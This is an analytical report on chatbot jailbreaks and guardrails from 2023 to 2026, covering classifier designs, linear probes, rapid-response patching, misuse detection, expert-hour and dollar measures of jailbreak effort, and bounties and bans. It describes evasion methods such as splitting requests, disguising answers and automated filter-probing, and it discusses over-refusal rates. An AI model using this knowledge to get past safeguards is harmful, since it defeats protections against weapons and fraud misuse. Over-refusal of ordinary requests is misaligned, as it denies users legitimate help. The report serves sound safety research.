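A partial jailbreak may be of limited use for a task with many steps. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a rate based on their best red teamer. The chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row would be about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). But a real attacker could retry or look up the missing steps elsewhere, so this figure is more an illustration than an estimate.

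The test's main weakness is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for a commercial chatbot. The result shows that a filter can hold off skilled attackers for thousands of hours if it is also allowed to refuse nearly half of ordinary traffic.

The team then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons and used a smaller model for the classifiers. In automated tests, which included kinds of attack left out of the training data, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Human red teamers had thoroughly tested the earlier, impractical version but not this one, so the published evidence for the practical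 version in 2025 came only from automated tests.

Sharma and colleagues also compared the layers, using a sample of the red teamers' prompts.

| Guardrails | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The figure for the unguarded model is probably low because all the rewording left many prompts with little harmful content to extract. Refusal training made surprisingly little difference, perhaps partly because the red teamers wrote these prompts for a model that already had it.

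### The cheaper version of 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that people had found ways around the original design. Each classifier worked alone, so attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces to get past the input classifier, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the question.

These disguises also make the model less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive poor advice. But the gap between the two attack scores suggests that a better disguise could reduce accuracy less.

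Anthropic's answer was an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the question. This cost 50% more than the older pair, so the team looked for savings. It first put a cheap classifier in front, which passed about a tenth of the traffic to a more accurate one. It then replaced the cheap classifier with a "linear probe", which works on numbers that the main model has already computed while writing. The probe's estimate is

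p = σ(w·x + b)

where x is the list of those numbers, w and b are learned weights, and σ turns the result into a probability. This takes almost no extra computing. For one openly available model of Google's, Cunningham and colleagues calculate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe, compared with roughly eight billion for a small separate classifier. To prevent a single odd word from blocking an answer, they average the score over neighbouring tokens.

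In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The two scores then count almost equally.

| System | Computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
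| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

(Costs are relative to the first system. A serious jailbreak answered more than five of eight questions on weapons with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.)

The "40x" reduction in computing that the researchers advertise compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of the four. Compared with the original pair, the reduction is still nearly thirtyfold.

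Cunningham and colleagues compare their over-refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The improvement is smaller when measured against their own version of the older design, which had a rate of 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four serious jailbreaks, so finding only one could easily be luck. The team also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, whereas red teamers had found four against the original pair that answered every question at half detail, after 27 hours each on average. But experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, using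 automated tools and a lot of effort.

All of these tests concerned weapons of mass destruction. The filters would not block a custom GPT that writes phishing emails or university essays. OpenAI has used a similarly narrow design, in which a fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology and a second one, which needs more compute, runs only if it is.

### Repairing the filter after a new jailbreak

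If an operator can repair a filter quickly, the filter doesn't have to withstand every future attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Rapid Response*. After observing a few examples of a new jailbreak, the operator uses a model to generate many variants, then retrains the filter on them. The first step, which the researchers call "proliferation", helped the filter generalise from so few examples. In their benchmark, the best method substantially reduced the success rate of the observed jailbreaks and of related new ones, with a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests.

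The operator has to notice a jailbreak before it can respond. Noticing was easy with Godmode GPT and much harder with the "Anarchy" prompts, which users tried to keep off public sites. Peng and colleagues say real-time detection needs more research.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has used a new method to detect misuse, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). Claude rates each conversation straight after responding, recording whether the request looked harmful, what kind of harm was involved, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should look at the case. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

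On Claude Fable 5, these ratings flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the urgent ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both methods missed. A 1% false-positive rate would also produce 10,000 false flags per million harmless conversations, which would be too many for a filter that blocks people but manageable for a list that reviewers sort by urgency. Zhang and colleagues say the method has already revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

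Fable 5 underwent an unusually public repair in its first month. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 with classifiers against dangerous cybersecurity requests. Amazon researchers then got past them and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

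Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic redeployed the model the next day. The targeted repair, made under great pressure, therefore took at most about two and a half weeks, including discussions with the government.

The 99% figure applies to the reported technique and doesn't measure how the classifier would perform against determined attempts to alter that technique, which is how users had got round earlier patches. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, the bypass had posed little danger, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration.

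### Safer answers in place of refusals

A model trained to refuse harmful requests often has to infer the user's intent. Someone who asks how thieves start a car without the key may be a thief, a novelist or a worried owner, and a user writing a jailbreak prompt can give whatever reason is most likely to get an answer.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that depends less on the user's story, because the developers judge the answer instead of the user's apparent intention. They first train the model on examples in which it reasons through OpenAI's written policies. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model loses points for an unsafe answer, in proportion to how much harm it could do, and gains points for a helpful one. The help can be indirect, such as a warning or a safer alternative. Asked about the car, a model trained this way might explain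 how immobilisers work and suggest a locksmith, but leave out working instructions.

OpenAI used the method for GPT-5 and compared the model with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer on questions that have both harmless and harmful uses, and much more helpful. It still gave some unsafe answers, but they tended to be less harmful. This may be the most relevant result for jailbreaks, because an attacker who succeeds gains less.

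With this method, an attacker who would get nothing from a refusal may get a little from each general answer, and a patient one could try to assemble the pieces. The designers try to prevent this by keeping partial answers too general to act on, but the model has to determine in every answer how much detail is too much.

Other researchers prefer to keep the refusal and improve its wording. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a technique that adds an explanation and a constructive alternative when the model declines, without changing which requests are allowed. This should make guardrails less annoying, but it does nothing to stop a jailbreak that gets the model to misjudge whether a request is allowed.

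### The layers in the products of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now combine several of these repairs. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and later detection of misuse. OpenAI had already added classifiers to the preceding GPT-5.6 that read the model's internal activations, much as Anthropic's probe does. These classifiers look for cyber abuse.

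Part of the newer work on Astra changed the model itself. In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get past any classifiers. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones.

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This arrangement began with the first versions in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes Fable's extra safeguards as preventing certain tasks in fields where the same knowledge can help or harm.

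The classifiers sit among other layers, namely access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk uses, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), which they should also block in Fable.
- Low-risk uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, which they block fairly often.
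- Benign uses, such as debugging, which they should allow but sometimes block by mistake.

This scheme leaves out several things that matter for custom GPTs. The cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud or social engineering without a technical attack, although separate classifiers block some related topics. Social engineering was one of the tests on which Ogundoyin and colleagues found the widest gap between custom GPTs and plain models. Anthropic also doesn't try to stop people from extracting Claude's system prompt, and it publishes its own system prompts.

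Companies and jailbreakers can disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. After Fable 5 came out, Pliny, the builder of Godmode GPT, posted screenshots of what appeared to be useful answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. That definition is reasonable for setting priorities, but it is much narrower than the one DAN's creators had in mind.

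### What blocking costs everyone else

An operator can always make a classifier catch more by lowering the threshold at which it blocks. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, blocking many requests that were probably harmless to leave a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. It made this margin larger than for any earlier model, and at first it blocked almost all biology requests.

According to Anthropic figures quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions involved no block.

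Instead of moving the threshold, developers can make the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which can reduce false alarms without letting more attacks through. In August, Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology blocks by about 85%, mostly benefiting people with questions about health or schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits, so professional biologists still couldn't use the model for much of their work.

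Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If version 5.1 had kept the August level, biology blocks would now be about 9% of their launch level (0.15 × 0.6), though the two tests may not be comparable.

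Small percentages become large numbers on a popular service. When Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds for their practical classifiers, they allowed at most 0.5% more false alarms on longer conversations from Zhao and colleagues' logs. (They allowed up to 5% on single questions, and on a set of harmless questions designed to test over-refusal.) Suppose a service handles a billion messages a day, nearly all of them harmless, and treat each published rate as if it applied to single messages:

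| Rate of refusal | Where the rate comes from | Messages blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | Anthropic's red-teamed prototype | 440 million |
| 0.5% | The limit for the practical version | 5 million |
| 0.38% | The increase measured for that version | 3.8 million |
| 0.05% | The system of 2026 | 500,000 |

Suppose that one message in 100,000 is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, which is surely too high, and that the filter stops 95% of such attempts. It would correctly block 9,500 messages a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, about 99.8% of all blocked messages would be harmless. At 0.05%, the share would still be about 98%.

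An operator may well accept some wrongful blocks, since a blocked homework question does far less damage than a successful weapon. Someone who sends 20 messages a day would be wrongly blocked about once every ten days at a rate of 0.5%, and once every hundred days at 0.05%. But Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in blocks for questions about chemistry, so a chemistry student would be wrongly blocked much more often than someone who asks for recipes.

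The same false alarms can also affect work that seems unrelated to the forbidden subject. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks that involved no cybersecurity. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) found this explanation in a footnote to Anthropic's results.

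Anthropic softens the effect of a block by passing the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. With Fable 5.2, Opus 4.8 answers blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers those on biology. Users still get an answer, but those with bad intentions get it from a less capable model. Users should also know about the switch, because a person who doesn't know that a guardrail was triggered can't rephrase the question or complain about a mistake. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the immediate outcry when Anthropic planned to quietly lower the quality of Fable 5's answers to people who seemed to be developing rival language models.

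The weaker model also needs guardrails. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the model that the safeguards had switched to.

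## How much effort a jailbreak takes, 2023 to 2026

In May 2026 Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, told OpenAI that it could get ChatGPT to produce gory and sexualised images. It had made a small change to a harmless prompt that people were sharing online. OpenAI sent an automated reply. The researchers later noticed what they took to be an attempt to block the prompt, and they got round it with minor changes. In June the BBC asked OpenAI about the images, and the company said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The researchers altered the prompt slightly again and reported that it still worked.

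Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026), a summary of the BBC's story, gives this order of events. Most of it relies on claims by Mindgard, which specialises in security testing and benefits from the publicity. The first block is also an inference, much as DAN users assumed a patch whenever a prompt stopped working. But the BBC reviewed examples of the images, and OpenAI is unlikely to have added safeguards against a problem that didn't exist.

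The prompt didn't ask for violence or sex, so a filter on incoming messages had nothing obvious to detect. A check on the finished image should do better, and OpenAI says it has several layers of image protection, but these images got past them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images* reports that Mindgard had earlier found ChatGPT could produce nude deepfakes of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed that problem, but the researchers then supplied a new example made by another method.

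In July Mindgard showed that the jailbreak also worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). OpenAI's patches could not fix the problem in Grok.

To measure whether guardrails in general have become harder to beat, researchers have to attack many models over several years and record the effort, because one persistent prompt is not enough evidence.

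### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. Its testers pose as attackers and try to get answers that the operator forbids.

In an early round of testing in 2024, UK researchers used basic jailbreak techniques on four models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that the models gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when the researchers tried the same attack five times. Trying an attack five times makes a model look weaker than trying it once, but these models still took little effort to break.

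Later tests measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the main results for 2024 and 2025, and the institute's Xander Davies gave others in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025).

| System | Forbidden topic | Expert time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A leading system of 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| A leading system released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
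| One system, tested on two topics | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same system | Other harmful content | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence that defenders have made jailbreaks harder. On the older system, the tester only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness. The newer one required a new jailbreak and about 40 times as much work. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

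But the institute doesn't name the two systems. If they came from different companies, some of the gap may reflect how much each company had invested in guardrails rather than six months of general progress. The institute also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. Each time in the table probably also depends partly on luck, since a tester who happens to try the right idea first will finish sooner.

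The extra hours delayed the attacker, but the two jailbreaks performed about equally well. The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and says these jailbreaks produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without guardrails.

The 2026 result concerns GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model already available in ChatGPT. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks the model carries out as an agent over several steps, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version, so we don't know whether the updates blocked the jailbreak or how long a new one would have taken.

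The cyberattack jailbreak took six hours, close to the seven needed for biological misuse on the better-defended of the two earlier systems. OpenAI's cyber guardrails may therefore have caught up with the best biology guardrails from about a year earlier. The comparison is loose, because the requests, the models and perhaps the testers were different.

The gap between topics on a single system is easier to interpret and nearly as large, at five hours compared with ten minutes. The institute gives two reasons for such gaps. Some guardrails, such as extra monitoring models, cover only one kind of request, and a topic with few harmless uses is easier to block without hindering ordinary users. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but a phishing email looks much like a real email from a bank, and an essay written for a cheat looks exactly like a model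 answer.

The most common purposes of the misused GPTs that Shen and colleagues found in the GPT Store were illegal activity, fraud and economic harm, so the seven-hour figure is of little use for judging most of those bots. The institute's testers didn't need a jailbreak for some harmful requests.

More capable models don't necessarily have better guardrails. When the institute compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance in a public attack competition, capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that its monitoring model doesn't. The time and money a company spends on defence seem to matter much more.

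### Copied prompts and attackers who adapt

Most people who want to jailbreak a chatbot lack an expert's skill and time, so they copy something from a forum. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) tested how well that still worked. They built programs that searched Reddit, Discord, GitHub and X by keyword for jailbreaks and similar attacks, then used a language model to filter out irrelevant posts. They collected 198 attacks from January to May 2025 and tested them, along with altered versions, on nine commercial models. Attacks from Discord, Reddit and GitHub succeeded only 1% to 3% of the time.

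In 2023, the average copied jailbreak got GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer about two thirds of forbidden questions. The fall to a few per cent is too large for differences between the two studies to explain easily, though they used different questions and judged answers differently, and the models would have answered many of the 2023 questions without a jailbreak.

Gasmi and colleagues draw a more alarming conclusion, describing psychological manipulation as the dominant threat to current models because it worked significantly better than technical tricks. That comparison shows which copied attacks were most successful, but with overall success rates this low, it doesn't show that any were a great danger. The researchers also found that attacks often failed to transfer from one model to another, which makes a forum prompt less useful to someone who doesn't know which model it was written for.

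*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. The original tests had apparently measured performance against existing attacks, which a designer can prepare for.

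Success rates of 1% to 3% and over 90% can both be right because the studies used different methods. Gasmi and colleagues used recent prompts from public forums, which operators can also read, while Nasr and colleagues studied a particular defence and kept trying until an attack succeeded. Even trying copied prompts one after another would narrow the gap. If each prompt has an independent 2% chance of working on a given question, at least one of 100 different prompts will work about 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Similar prompts tend to fail together, which lowers the figure, but learning from the failures should work better than picking prompts at random.

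After OpenAI patched one model in November 2023, most of the copied prompts stopped working on it, but a few rewrites of the best prompt restored much of its effectiveness.

The 90% figure doesn't apply directly to commercial chatbots either. Nasr and colleagues attacked the defences one at a time, while a large operator combines several and can close the account of someone who keeps attacking. The study is better evidence that a low attack success rate in a defender's own tests means little unless the attackers knew which defence they faced and had time to adapt to it.

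### Automated search

Programs can also search for jailbreaks, which makes expert hours a less dependable measure of security. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a fully automated method of finding universal jailbreaks. It defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and an OpenAI input classifier, and the institute believes it was the first automated attack to beat either. Humans had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers, with only one complete success (a separate test from the 4,720 hours that red teamers spent on the prototype).

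The only information the program received about its target was whether the filter had blocked each message, which an ordinary customer would also know. But the program presumably has to trigger a great many blocks to learn from them, and an operator who watches for that pattern could notice the attack before it succeeds. Developing the method also took specialists, and the institute works with companies so that they can prepare for such attacks before criminals use them.

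The American nonprofit FAR.AI has measured the effort in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) describes a toolkit that automatically combines parts of known jailbreaks. The researchers sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. They defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The domains included chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

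| Model | Universal jailbreak found? | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | Yes | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Yes | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | No | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | No | Over $14,000 |

All four models faced the same attacks under the same conditions, so the comparison is fairer than most. By these estimates, the two best-defended models would cost at least 240 times as much to break as Grok. Some of the attack parts that worked came from public forums and code collections, where FAR.AI says a person could find them in about 15 minutes.

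The $14,000 is a lower limit and depends on this toolkit. FAR.AI held back some attacks, and its headline figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. On some models, expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so that model wasn't secure against everyone either.

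FAR.AI argues that the companies with weaker safeguards could fix their models with existing technology, since every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which a defence exists. This finding partly reflects the method, because a toolkit made from known attacks will mostly find known weaknesses. Stronger evidence is that the same attacks failed on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which already had such defences. Other companies with the money to train a leading model could presumably afford to copy them.

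### The models of late 2026

Figures for OpenAI's newest models can show whether the trend has continued, although most come from the company itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two kinds of jailbreak test on the model, which was released in September. Both attack the model without the classifiers that normally protect it.

One test uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacking models wrote them to beat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If these rates come from this set, as seems likely, they exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI did make the test harder for Astra by taking half of the prompts from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training.

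The other test is closer to the problem that Nasr and colleagues identified. An automated attacker converses with the model and adapts its approach to the answers. OpenAI allows the attacker a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them, so a small failure rate per attempt becomes a large overall failure rate when many attempts are allowed. Astra did better than earlier models. The attackers differed considerably from those in its training, which suggests that it had learned more than a list of known tricks.

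OpenAI also checks Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which is sensible because old prompts have often come back in new wording. It also trained the model to refuse more when the company has flagged a user as a possible high risk, so a persistent attacker may face stricter guardrails than someone who asks the same question once.

Since 7 October, paying ChatGPT customers have had GPT-6 Sol and free users GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese news article on OpenAI's results. Both resisted the adaptive attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget. In tests where a user tries to override instructions from OpenAI or a developer, GPT-6 Sol followed those instructions 99.99% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 99.79%, so Luna failed roughly 20 times as often.

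Such scores are encouraging for a builder who wants a recipe assistant to stick to recipes, but they have little relevance if the builder's own instructions are the jailbreak.

Within three months, OpenAI's next release had apparently lost some of the recent gains in jailbreak resistance. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November and covers new versions of Astra and Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes its summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI had seen "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and responded by changing which high-risk requests both models refuse. Mowshowitz approves of the plain reporting and says the change made up for part of the loss.

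The same models improved greatly against a different attack, in which people try to extract the hidden reasoning that a model writes before it answers so they can train their own model on it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes the company's own test, which used strong automated attackers that adapted their attempts. Their average success rate fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra with new safeguards. This isn't a jailbreak in the usual sense, and hidden reasoning may be easier to protect than forbidden knowledge, since ordinary users rarely need to see it.

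### Is a higher price enough?

Sceptics have argued since ChatGPT's first day that defence can't win, because a request can take endless forms, no filter can cover them all, and an attacker needs only one that works. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, called the companies' task "mountainous" in remarks on the Mindgard case quoted by IBTimes UK, and said that better protections often lead to new ways of evading them. The UK institute's unbroken run of universal jailbreaks is strong evidence for the sceptics' main claim.

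The best reply is that a filter can miss countless phrasings and still be useful if those phrasings are rare enough that most attackers give up or attract attention before finding one. The rise in the time needed to find a jailbreak, from ten minutes to seven hours, suggests that companies can make such phrasings rarer. Filters that check answers also help, because they depend less on how the question is worded. The reply is much weaker for essays and phishing emails, where the forbidden answer looks like a permitted one.

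The institute argues that guardrails can delay misuse, though it doesn't expect them to prevent all of it. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so somebody will eventually offer the same ability without guardrails. If the most capable chatbots are hard to jailbreak until then, governments and companies have a period to prepare, sometimes called an "adaptation buffer". They could use it, for example, to fix software flaws before cheap unguarded models can find them.

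Most accounts that shared jailbreak prompts in 2023 did so only once, and visitors to a jailbroken bot needed no skill. People who put so little effort into everyday misuse would presumably give up if a jailbreak took them an hour, let alone seven.

But only one person has to pay to find a jailbreak. If someone spends $14,000 and shares the result with 1,000 people, it has cost $14 per person, and a custom GPT is a convenient way to share it. A high price therefore protects a chatbot only if the operator finds and patches the shared copies quickly. The low success rates of the prompts that Gasmi and colleagues collected suggest that operators usually do deal with public copies. People who keep a jailbreak secret, as the users of "Anarchy" tried to, may get to use it for longer, but fewer people benefit.

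Attackers can also switch to another chatbot. FAR.AI thinks everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest of the leading models, which cost $58 to break in July. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, according to Davies, and their developers can't patch copies people already have. Any of these models could write a phishing email, so better guardrails on ChatGPT may only change which one an attacker uses, though attackers who need the most capable models have fewer choices.

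Stronger safeguards also affect ordinary users. OpenAI's cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. OpenAI acknowledged that this could inconvenience harmless users, and let them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

An easier way to make jailbreaks less useful is to act on reports from the people who find them. Mindgard gave OpenAI the details of its prompt in May, before any newspaper or broadcaster had covered it. Mindgard says OpenAI sent an automated reply and added a block that was easy to evade, and did more only after the BBC called.

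## Account bans, bounties, community closures and lawsuits, 2024 to 2026

An operator can also act on the people who write, sell or use jailbreaks. Between 2024 and 2026, AI companies banned some of these people and paid others for their findings. Reddit closed a jailbreaking forum with more than 229,000 members, and Microsoft sued a group that sold access to AI services with the guardrails bypassed. How well these measures work depends on the person's motives. Cash rewards won't interest people who jailbreak for an audience, and people who trade in stolen accounts lose little when one is banned.

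### Reasons for jailbreaking

DAN's creators told reporters they enjoyed the challenge or objected to what they saw as censorship or political bias. The complaint about over-refusal has some basis. Anthropic's classifiers at first blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5, so a biology student who looked for a way around them in June 2026 may have had no harmful purpose.

Others describe jailbreaking as public testing. Pliny, who built Godmode GPT, identifies as a red teamer, and the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that researchers have defended jailbreaking as necessary for understanding AI's limits and making it safer. Public testing also brings the tester attention, so it is hard to tell whether a jailbreaker wants to test the model or get noticed.

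Some people jailbreak chatbots for money, like the sellers of the underground services that Lin and colleagues studied, but many just want the forbidden material. Mwende (2025), in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, retells a WIRED investigation of a Reddit thread in which a user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini. Another user replied with the altered picture. The complaint that chatbots refuse too much is a poor excuse here, because the guardrail protects the woman in the photo rather than the person prompting the chatbot.

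### Account bans

OpenAI told WIRED that it takes action against people who generate explicit deepfakes, which can include banning their accounts. It also said that earlier in 2025 it had loosened some guardrails on adult bodies in nonsexual situations. In WIRED's limited tests, basic requests in plain English produced bikini deepfakes, so some people at risk of a ban may not have needed a jailbreak.

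The *Terms of Service* (2026) of Grok's operator, now called SpaceXSI, allow it to delete an account without notice if it decides, at its sole discretion, that the user broke the rules. The user can appeal by email, and anyone it has removed before may not use the service again. But the terms also allow people to use Grok without logging in where that option exists, and an account ban does little to keep them out there.

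The version of Grok inside the social network X falls under X's own terms, which changed on 15 January 2026. According to PiunikaWeb, Pliny noticed that the new terms explicitly forbid jailbreaking, along with prompt engineering and prompt injection meant to override safety controls. Users who break the rule can lose their accounts. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company's summary for users, does not mention jailbreaking, only "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services" and users' responsibility for their prompts and outputs.

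X also warned in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, expressed doubt about the threat on the grounds that X's moderation is generally dysfunctional.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports about the misuse they detect. In *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya highlights a state-sponsored group that turned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into an autonomous attack platform. The use of Claude to improve phishing emails fell by 8.6%, which the firm takes as a sign that attackers have moved on to more serious uses. They may also have moved their phishing to other chatbots. Anthropic can detect misuse only of its own models, and the firm notes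 that Anthropic's data probably understate what the most capable attackers do.

People who buy accounts in bulk can easily replace a banned one. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes a group in Vietnam that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them, along with tools for getting past identity checks. After Microsoft seized the group's infrastructure in 2023, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60%. Chatbot bans probably have the same weakness, though these weren't chatbot accounts. A ban should deter a paying customer with years of saved conversations much more than a criminal who has bought a hundred logins.

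### Paying for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI have also offered money for jailbreaks, mostly for universal ones that could help someone make a weapon. The prototype test described earlier paid up to $15,000. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* then announced a higher maximum of $25,000 for jailbreaks of a system the company had not yet released.

OpenAI set out a similar challenge in *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025). Contestants had to find one prompt that got answers to ten biology and chemistry questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. The first team to get all ten answers using several prompts could still earn $10,000. OpenAI reduced the number of questions to five in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) and later doubled the reward in *Bio bug bounty* (2026).

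| Programme | Task | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, unreleased system | Universal jailbreak on weapons of mass destruction | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (August 2025) | One prompt, ten questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | One prompt, five questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 (2026) | Universal jailbreak | $50,000 |

(After 27 July 2026, only jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 qualified for OpenAI's reward.)

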